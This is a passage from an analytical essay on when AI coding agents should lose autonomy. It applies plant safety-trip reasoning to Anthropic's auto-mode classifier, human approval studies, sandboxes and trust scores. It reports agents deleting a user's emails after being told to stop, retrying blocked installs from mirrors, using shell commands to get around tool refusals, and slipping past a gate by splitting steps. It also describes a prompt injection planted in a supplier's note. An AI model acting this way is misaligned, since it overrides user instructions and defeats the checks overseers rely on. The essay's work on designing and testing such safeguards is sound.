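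Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads and do not regard the results as contradictory. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real work and had seemed wrong to someone at the time or afterwards. Ji and colleagues instead placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so that an ordinary-looking command could be allowed for one and forbidden for the other. This tests whether the classifier can judge if the user's consent covers a particular action, which Anthropic had already identified as its weak point.

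Auto mode's classifier seems to have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions that affected a single object, but 77.6% of those with the widest reach. Its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% in a low-risk setting to 34.8% in a high-risk one.

For ordinary work, 81% is probably too high, since most requests are less ambiguous than those in the study. But 17% may be too low for users who give vague instructions about shared systems. The study tested the April 2026 version. Anthropic has since replaced the classifier's default model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5 and given it more context. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, also no longer run automatically. In November 2026, most other edits in the project folder still ran without review.

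## How much protection does human approval give once an agent is returned to it?

When a plant trips, its closed valves keep it safe whether or not anyone is watching. An agent returned to human approval still proposes actions, and a dangerous one takes effect as soon as a person approves it. Approval mode is therefore a safe state only if the reviewer notices dangerous requests and refuses them. In a large test that Anthropic published in August 2026, reviewers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous requests. Smaller studies under other conditions found refusal rates between about 45% and 76%.

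### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

Anthropic reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, which took place in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

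The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

By the standards of a safety trip, a reviewer who misses 86% of demands gives almost no protection. The reviewer's risk reduction factor is 1/0.864, or about 1.2, and the classifier's is about 9. SIL 1 requires at least 10.

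The people caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Replacing the classifier with a person would have raised the share missed from 11% to 86%.

For a demotion trigger, the most important result in the table is that testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands (85%) that the classifier would have blocked. When Claude Code pauses auto mode after repeated blocks, it asks the user about an action that the classifier has just refused. The testers did not know the classifier's verdict, though, and a user who did might be more careful.

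The human rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic does not say how the study chose when each tester would see it. If careless testers also got through more prompts, some of the fall would reflect which testers reached 50 prompts.

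The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours the classifier. When Ji and colleagues made the danger depend on what the user had consented to, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this test, so the results cover only the error of allowing dangerous commands.

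### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users who reject 3% could be catching every dangerous request, but only a test with known dangerous commands can show whether they are.

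Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. They evidently read plans more critically, but a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or does not do what they wanted, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

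These habits weaken approval mode as a fallback in two ways. First, users who are tired of prompts can bypass them, as operators do with a troublesome trip. Suppose a quarter of the users returned to approval did so, and the rest missed only 10% of dangerous actions. The group would still miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 33%. Second, the broad rules that auto mode suspends apply again when the user switches to another mode. If an automatic pause also restores them, some commands that the classifier used to check would run unchecked.

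### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level tested.

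These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions flagged in each mode.

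Users also chose their own mode, and people who opted in to auto mode may have had different work or better backups. Still, the comparison is evidence that manual approval does not reliably prevent serious harm, since the harmful actions happened in sessions where a person was supposed to be checking.

### Independent studies of approval

Outside researchers have found higher refusal rates than Anthropic, in conditions where bad requests were far more common.

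Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and 5.9% of those the task required. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

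*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

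They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different prompt. Half of the 12 requests that each volunteer judged were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
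| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

Fuller prompts more than halved the misses but increased false refusals, the same trade-off as with sensors. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence helped further, but that gain could be due to chance because each group had only 20 people.

These rates probably would not hold in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer taking 33 seconds over each would read for about nine hours to reach a dangerous one. It is hard to stay attentive for that long, and skimming may seem reasonable to someone who has never seen a bad request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this kind of reviewer fatigue, but its curve comes from a simulation and still needs to be tested with real reviewers.

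Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

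People who are careful in other ways may still approve an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, and 43% among those who did not. Heavier use did not explain the gap between the last two groups, as far as the survey could measure it. Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, who may well overstate how carefully they read.

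Missing and unclear prompts also appear in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (some involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

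### Does a demotion make the reviewer more alert?

A person who has just learned that a classifier blocked three actions may review the next one more carefully. A small experiment gives some support for this, but suggests that the effect fades quickly.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code failed a visible check, and in two others it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

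Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. The experiment also used faulty code rather than permission prompts. But if attention does fade this fast, returning an agent to human approval would help with the request that triggered the change and do little for later ones.

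Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also argue that a person who leaves the work to an agent gets less practice and follows the details less closely, and so becomes less prepared over time to judge the agent's actions when it hands them back. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, and Clarke raises a similar concern about plant operators who go for years without an emergency. Approval is hard after a demotion in the fourth hour of an unattended session, because the person has to judge an action without having followed the steps that led to it.

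### Other places to send an agent

Other fallbacks depend less on sustained human attention than approving each step does, but each restricts the work or has its own weakness.

| Fallback | What the agent can still do | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Anything the person approves | Attention at every prompt |
| Approval of one plan | Anything in the plan | A complete plan that the agent keeps to |
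| Sandbox | Change things inside a boundary | The boundary, and what lies inside it |
| Read-only access | Read and report | Which data and networks it can reach |
| Full stop | Nothing | Whether the work can be left as it is |

**Plan review** requires one careful decision instead of many quick ones, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it among the alternatives to per-action oversight, which it describes as "already showing strain". But an approved plan does not bind the agent unless software enforces it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a sound plan before the agent read the supplier's note, and the plan would not have mentioned the raw rows.

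A sandbox, like a closed valve, works without anyone watching. OpenAI (2026) lets Codex run on its staff's computers only in a read-only mode or in one that limits where it can write. Codex can reach known network destinations, but some destinations are blocked and unfamiliar ones need approval. Administrators set these requirements, and users cannot override them, even when they are tired of prompts. However, Anthropic notes that each new capability must be configured, and that any task requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

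**Read-only access** is stricter still. The agent can investigate a fault and draft a repair, but cannot carry it out. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Read-only access does not protect secrets, though, because an agent that can read a password file and also send web requests can leak the passwords without changing any files.

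Stopping an agent completely requires no human reviewer, but something outside the agent has to enforce the stop. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Even an enforced stop cannot undo emails or payments the agent has already sent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may be ineffective when an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible.

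### When stopping halfway does harm

Stopping an agent is usually harmless if it hasn't changed anything yet, but stopping it partway through a job can leave a system worse off than if the agent had finished or never started, much as the refinery power cut left tarry oil to solidify in the pipes.

A database migration, which changes how a database stores its records, is a good example. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations on a production database, meaning one in live use. Suppose an agent has permission to reorganise the customer records of an online shop:

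1. It takes the shop offline so that no records change during the move.
2. It copies a million records into a new structure, in 100 batches of 10,000.
3. It starts the new version of the shop's software, which reads the new structure.
4. It checks the result and puts the shop back online.
5. It deletes the old records.

A stop before step 1 only delays the work. A stop after batch 60 leaves the shop closed with 400,000 records still to copy. If nobody notices until morning, the shop loses a night's sales. Someone who reopens it with the new software, unaware that the copying is incomplete, will find 400,000 customers missing. A stop between steps 4 and 5 does little harm, because the shop is working and the old records still exist.

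Databases offer partial protection. A program can group changes into a transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all, so an interruption cancels the whole group. But canceling it does not undo an email or a bank transfer. If an agent stops after sending 300 of 500 refunds and has kept no record of which ones it sent, restarting from the beginning pays 300 customers twice.

Switching the agent to read-only access halfway through the migration has the same effect as stopping it, because the agent can no longer finish the copying or reverse it. Approval mode is more flexible, since a person can let the agent finish or tell it to restore the old version. But the person has to know that the shop is offline. If the prompt shows only the command for batch 61, they may refuse it out of caution and unknowingly keep the shop closed.

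## How should the trade-off shape a demotion trigger for an AI agent?

Engineers who build agents disagree about how easily an agent should lose its autonomy. Some want sensitive triggers because putting a healthy agent back under supervision does little harm compared with leaving a failing one unsupervised. Others expect people to switch off any protection that interrupts them too often. The two groups make different assumptions about how much harm an unnecessary demotion does and whether the people affected can bypass the trigger.

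### The case for and against sensitive triggers

The engineering blog tianpan.co argues for sensitivity, on the ground that an unnecessary rollback costs much less than a missed deterioration. It recommends returning an agent automatically to its previous level of autonomy in any of these cases:

- Its error rate exceeds 5% over an hour.
- People override it twice as often as usual over four hours.
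- A single transaction exceeds a fixed sum.

Slower trends, such as a gradual rise in overrides, go to a team that reviews them within a day.

This advice fits a company that runs a service, such as an agent that issues refunds. The trigger alerts an on-call engineer, and the customers waiting for refunds cannot disable it. Even there, the blog may understate the harm of a false demotion, since it also warns that demotion damages trust in the agent.

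The hourly trigger can also trip falsely quite often when traffic is low. Suppose an agent handles 20 refunds an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, an error rate the company accepts. Two errors in an hour exceed the 5% limit, and the chance of at least two is about 1.7%. If the agent works around the clock, it loses its autonomy without good reason on about one day in three. At 200 refunds an hour, it takes eleven errors to exceed the limit, which practically never happens by chance. A trigger based on a rate therefore also needs a minimum number of errors.

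Taneja and Weber (2026) argue the opposite in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They say operators eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action, which leaves them less protected than if they had never installed it. They do not measure how often this happens, and their company makes a gate designed to interrupt less.

Some evidence suggests that users of AI agents also turn off safeguards that interrupt them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes coding tools that offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and reports that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether. These users are individuals who experience every interruption themselves and can stop the interruptions with a click.

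Anthropic's published error rates allow a rough estimate of how much bypassing would cancel the benefit of a more sensitive check. The first stage of its classifier, used alone, misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. Both stages together miss 17% and block 0.4%. If users run a fraction b of their actions with no check, the stricter version misses

b + (1 − b) × 0.066

of dangerous actions, which reaches 17% when b is about 0.11. So if 21 times as many false blocks led users to bypass the check for 11% of their actions, the stricter version would protect them no better than the milder one. (This assumes that nobody bypasses the milder version and that dangerous actions are as common with the check off as with it on.) Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so 11% is quite possible. Where an administrator has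 locked the setting, b may be close to zero and the stricter version misses fewer dangerous actions.

Both camps can therefore be right about their own setting, but reducing interruptions does not help by itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who grow more likely to say yes with each prompt. The best policy depended on how fast they tired, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were important.

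### How much a single block proves

Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates of 0.4% and 17%, 100,000 actions would give these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or about 17%, are correct. This share matches the false-negative rate only by coincidence, and it depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about 68% of blocks would be correct, compared with about 2% if one in 10,000 were.

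A rule that demoted the agent at its first block would therefore be wrong five times out of six. In a session with 500 harmless reviewed actions, the chance of at least one false block is 87%, so most long sessions would end in a demotion. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting the agent continue after a block. A false block then usually requires one retry, whereas stopping the session each time would make long tasks impractical.

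### Three blocks in a row

Requiring several blocks in a row seems to solve this problem. If errors are independent, a three-block rule would wrongly demote the agent only about 6 times in 100 million actions.

But false blocks tend to repeat, because the classifier still lacks the same information when the agent retries. If each retry has a 50% chance of another false block, the probability becomes

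0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.001

or once in 1,000 actions. (The 50% is an assumption, more pessimistic than the 30% used earlier.) That is over 15,000 times as often as with independent errors. Compared with demotion at the first block, the three-block rule makes false demotions only four times rarer.

This is common-cause failure, because having one classifier judge nearly the same action three times is like taking three readings from one faulty transmitter. A quarter of false blocks become a full run of three, so the equivalent of a plant's β is about 25%, well above the 10% ceiling in the IEC 61508 checklist.

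Designers of AI systems still sometimes multiply error probabilities as if the errors were independent. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a governance scheme for large groups of agents, in which adjudicators approve or reject the agents' tasks. An adjudicator triggers an alert by approving 20 tasks in a row, and a watchdog can freeze activity after two alerts about the same adjudicator. For an honest adjudicator that approves 85% of tasks, *AgentCity* calculates a 3.9% chance of a false alert each month, then squares this to get a 0.15% chance of a false freeze. But an adjudicator that has had one run of good tasks may well have another. If there were a 50% chance that one false alert would lead to a second, the chance of a false freeze would be about 2%, or 13 times as high.

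A run of three blocks is also weaker evidence against the agent than it looks. Suppose that an agent always tries two more variants after a dangerous action is blocked, and that the classifier has an 83% chance of catching each one. In 100,000 actions, the 83 correct first blocks would lead to 57 runs of three, and the 400 false ones would lead to 100. Dangerous actions would account for only 36% of the runs, compared with 17% of single blocks. If the classifier's errors were independent, dangerous actions would account for nearly all of the runs.

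### Why a count cannot stop one irreversible action

If an agent tries once to delete a production database, the database survives only if the classifier blocks the command. A demotion rule that waits for three detections has no effect, because the count reaches one if the classifier blocks the command and stays at zero if it doesn't.

If an agent keeps trying, the three-block rule takes effect in time only if the classifier catches its first three attempts. As calculated earlier, at least one of the three gets through 43% of the time.

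A limit on total blocks is slower still. At the rates in the table, an agent accumulates 20 blocks after about 4,100 actions, and 16 or 17 of them are false. By then, there is about a 50% chance that at least one dangerous action has got through. Counting blocks can detect an agent that has been misbehaving for some time and stop it from trying endless variants, but only the check on each action can prevent a single irreversible action.

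### Setting the limit on misses first

Applying plant practice to these numbers suggests several design choices. These are inferences, because the supporting designs and studies test individual parts at most.

The first choice is to follow the SIL-first rule and set a limit on missed demotions before reducing false ones. This order would suit triggers for actions that can do permanent harm, since otherwise pressure from annoyed users will tend to loosen the trigger gradually.

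Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Suppose also that 2% of all actions, and 2% of the dangerous ones, could destroy data, and that backups fail to restore lost data one time in ten. The company will tolerate one permanent loss every five years, or 0.2 a year. Using both stages of the classifier, it can expect

20 × 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.34

permanent losses a year, which is too many. The first stage alone would reduce this to 0.13, but at a high price if the company used it for everything.

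| Check | False blocks per year | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages for all actions | 4,000 | 0.34 |
| First stage alone for destructive actions, both stages for the rest | 5,600 | 0.13 |
| First stage alone for all actions | 85,000 | 0.13 |

The mixed design meets the limit with only 1,600 more false blocks than the mildest design. The calculation assumes that the published error rates also hold for destructive actions, which nobody has shown, and that the backups fail independently of the classifier. The second assumption would fail if the agent had permission to delete the backups, because a single mistake could then defeat both layers.

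### Matching the trigger to the harm

In the mixed design, one vote is enough to stop a destructive action, as in 1oo2 voting. Some designs go further and use no vote. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers, which denies deletions in production and requires approval for them even in development. Taneja and Weber sort actions into 33 classes, and 13 of these, including deployments and changes to access rights, never become automatic, however good the agent's record.

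Another option is to make fewer actions irreversible. Of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the outcome was known, 40% involved harm that could not be fully undone. The paper presents a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Staging cannot undo sending an email or leaking a password, so actions like these still need a check beforehand.

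A count over a window suits errors that people can repair better than a single vote does. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) demotes an agent on a single skill when people correct too large a share of its recent outputs, so ordinary variation does not move it back and forth between levels. A window also catches harm that an agent spreads over many small steps. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?*, splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy limited only single payments, and never when it also limited the total over a period.

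Repeated blocks are harder to handle. Counting retries of the same action as one event would avoid many false demotions, but it would also hide an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result. It may be better to send the second block in a row to a different judge, such as a person who is asked one specific question. If half of all false blocks repeat, this would add about two unnecessary questions per 1,000 actions. Asking the same classifier a third time takes less effort but adds little information.

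Designers can also remove the cause of false blocks, much as plants try to reduce demands on a trip. When a reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises teams to adjust the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to a scratch folder. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. In Taneja and Weber's test, an agent following 53 sets of instructions triggered 170 interruptions. Letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would have removed 145 of them, leaving the 25 that concerned the most serious actions.

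### Demoting in steps

A demotion disrupts less work if it removes only the permissions in question, just as a partial shutdown disrupts less production than stopping a whole plant. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks. If an agent fails too often at one category of incident, it loses autonomy for that category alone. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system falls back to giving advice.

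In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built a version that works in steps. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. An anomaly, which can be a denied request or an action the surrounding system labels abnormal, multiplies the score by 0.7. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

| Anomalies in a row | Trust score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Full permissions |
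| 1 | 0.56 | No bank transfers, which require 0.8 in the sample policy |
| 2 | 0.39 | No write access |
| 3 | 0.27 | Sandbox, all permissions revoked |

This comes close to combining one vote for the most serious actions with a count for the rest. But AgentCap counts its own denials as anomalies, so three false denials with a common cause would put a healthy agent in the sandbox. It can also miss an agent that spaces out its forbidden attempts. Under the scoring rule, if an agent has at least 21 normal outcomes between attempts, its score never falls below 0.3, the sandbox threshold, although it does lose the right to make transfers.

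Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and the agent reached the sandbox after one to ten anomalies. Each trial included one legitimate request, which still went through, but one per trial is too few to estimate how often the system would falsely demote an agent.

The steps also need to suit the task. Removing an agent's write access halfway through a database migration may do more harm than leaving it in place for a few more minutes, so a trigger should let the agent reach a safe stopping point unless the migration itself is the danger.

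### Who restores autonomy, and on what evidence?

A plant's safety trip stays latched until someone resets it. By analogy, an agent should lose autonomy automatically but regain it only after a person has found out what happened. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes the first half of this rule, requiring no authorisation to reduce an agent's autonomy.

Other designs restore autonomy without a review. *AgentCity* ends a freeze after 72 hours by default. In AgentCap, an agent that loses the right to make transfers after one anomaly regains it after 79 normal outcomes, even if all 79 are routine reads that provide no evidence about transfers. Both limit the harm from a false demotion, but they also return autonomy to an agent whose fault nobody has found.

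A clean record after a demotion is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent completes N independent actions without a failure, the highest failure rate ε that this leaves open, with 95% confidence, follows from

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05

Taneja and Weber use this formula to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten are too few to rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 clean actions in a row. If one rejection resets the count, an agent that fails 5% of the time needs an average of 392 approvals to reach 59 in a row. They add that the count covers only actions a person has approved, so a clean record may reflect the reviewer's care as much as the agent's reliability.

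The agent in the worked example takes one dangerous action in 1,000, so it would need about 3,000 clean actions to show that its rate had fallen below that level, and few users would approve that many by hand. A reviewer can often learn more from the few actions that triggered the demotion. If the classifier lacked the information that a server belonged to the company, the user can add it and restore autonomy at once. If the agent was trying to get around a restriction, a hundred clean actions afterwards would not be reassuring.

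### Expiring bypasses and planted tests

Users will sometimes need to override a trigger, and experience in plants suggests that each bypass should be narrow, logged and temporary. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties an approval to one exact command and an expiry time, so an agent cannot reuse it for something else, whereas an "always allow" option has neither limit.

A log should also record how much work runs without a check, because bypassing weakens the most reliable checks the most, as it does with safety trips. If 5% of actions go unchecked, the overall miss rate rises from 17% to 21% for a weaker check, but from 1% to 6% for a more reliable one.

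The equivalent of a proof test for an agent is to insert dangerous actions that cannot take effect and record whether the classifier or the reviewer stops them. The blog tianpan.co recommends planting such cases to keep human supervisors attentive. They also help to interpret a low rate of corrections, which *The Digital Apprentice* points out may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Approval of a planted deletion indicates that the reviewer has stopped checking.

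The formula for clean records gives a test of 29 planted actions. A monitor that stops all of them has a miss rate below 10%, with 95% confidence. But a monitor that misses only 5% would pass less than a quarter of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses would fail fewer good monitors.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A seized shutdown valve fails at every demand until someone finds and repairs it, so more frequent proof tests lower its average probability of failure on demand. Testing a classifier measures its miss rate but does not lower it, because the classifier may catch one dangerous command and, a second later, miss another that looks like something the user allowed.

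*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes this objection more generally. Methods developed for hardware assume that parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, because of flaws in its design, and Khlaaf argues that methods based on random failure will not reveal those flaws in AI systems. She recommends starting from the hazards of the whole system and defining the conditions under which it is meant to operate. The objection rules out treating 17% as a fixed property of the classifier, the way one might treat a transmitter's failure rate. It does not affect the base-rate calculation, which only counts outcomes.

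The rate can change with every update, including an update to the agent alone. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four AI judges assessed conversations by two customer-service agents, and individual judges' errors depended on which agent they were judging. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was more lenient towards a Claude agent's failures. This difference was no longer detectable when any two of the four judges could reject a conversation, but only because the judges' biases happened to point in opposite directions. Taneja and Weber also report three cases in which a new release of their fixed-rule gate introduced false alarms. A plant can rely on a proof test for a year, but a company would have to repeat its planted tests whenever it changed the agent or the monitor.

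Adding more AI monitors helps less than their number suggests, because they often share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21)

which gives 3.5 for ten judges, the figure they report. It can never exceed 4.8, however many judges one adds, much as common causes limit the benefit of extra sensors.

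Choosing different models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between models from the same developer, which is a reason to mix suppliers. But it also found that errors overlap more between accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

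*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. The paper tentatively concludes that many methods of training safe AI share ways of failing. It doesn't cover monitoring, so it doesn't show how far an agent and its monitor share them. A sandbox or a fixed rule against deletion is less likely to fail when a language model misreads what the user wanted.

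The third difference is that an agent, unlike the pressure in a pipe, may look for a way around whatever blocks it. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. In one of Taneja and Weber's tests, the gate held an ordinary software installation for review, and the agent then tried to install the same software from a third-party mirror. The gate blocked that attempt as more dangerous than the first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 77 reports involving agents that could use shell commands to get around limits on their built-in tools, for example by deleting a file after the tool had refused.

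Blocking can therefore make the next attempt harder to recognise. Taneja and Weber's gate identified every dangerous command that they had only wrapped inside another command, but none of the three cases in which they had split the download, preparation and execution of a program into separate steps. A successful trip in a plant does not make the next demand more likely to be missed, but blocking an agent may, so a series of blocked attempts could end in a miss more often than a 17% chance per attempt suggests.

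### What functional-safety standards say about AI

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469) that offers information rather than requirements. It says that established functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some forbid it. It also warns that if a model keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the evidence that it is safe.

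TR 5469 covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and check it. They can do so fully for class I, partly for class II, and not at all for class III. A separate scale describes how the AI is used.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how a designer can apply the scheme. Its AI model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. An independent, conventional logic solver handles the emergency shutdown. This design puts the AI at usage level D, where existing methods of risk reduction still apply.

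Most demotion triggers lack that separation. The counter that demotes an agent after three blocks is conventional software, but it counts a language model's verdicts, which implies that an assessor would have to treat the model as part of the safety function. A sandbox that the agent cannot alter is closer to the hydrogen design. Functional safety also covers only some of the harm agents can do. It mainly concerns injury and damage to health or the environment, so a deleted customer database would often fall outside it.

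The successor to TR 5469 is TS 22440, *Functional safety and AI systems*, a three-part technical specification from ISO/IEC. Part 1, on requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024. ISO/IEC describes part 2 as guidance, with a scope much like that of the 2024 report. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still lists TS 22440 as under development and says no standard exists for AI in safety-critical systems.

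Researchers disagree about how far the older safety framework applies to AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects when an AI component in a car fails without warning and then takes the car to a safe state. It argues that this monitor can count as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The argument requires a property the monitor can check and a state that is safe. For a coding agent, it is harder to check whether the user consented, and the protection from human approval depends on how carefully the reviewer reads.

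*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows more selectively. It cites safety integrity levels as an example of matching required reliability to the consequences of failure, and mentions safe modes that reduce functionality but guarantee safety.

A good test result would not be enough to give an agent's monitor a SIL. To support a miss rate below 1%, the upper limit of SIL 2, a monitor would have to stop 299 out of 299 planted actions. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the monitor and to dangerous actions like the ones planted. Auto mode's miss rate was 17% in one test and 81% in another, which shows how much the choice of actions matters.
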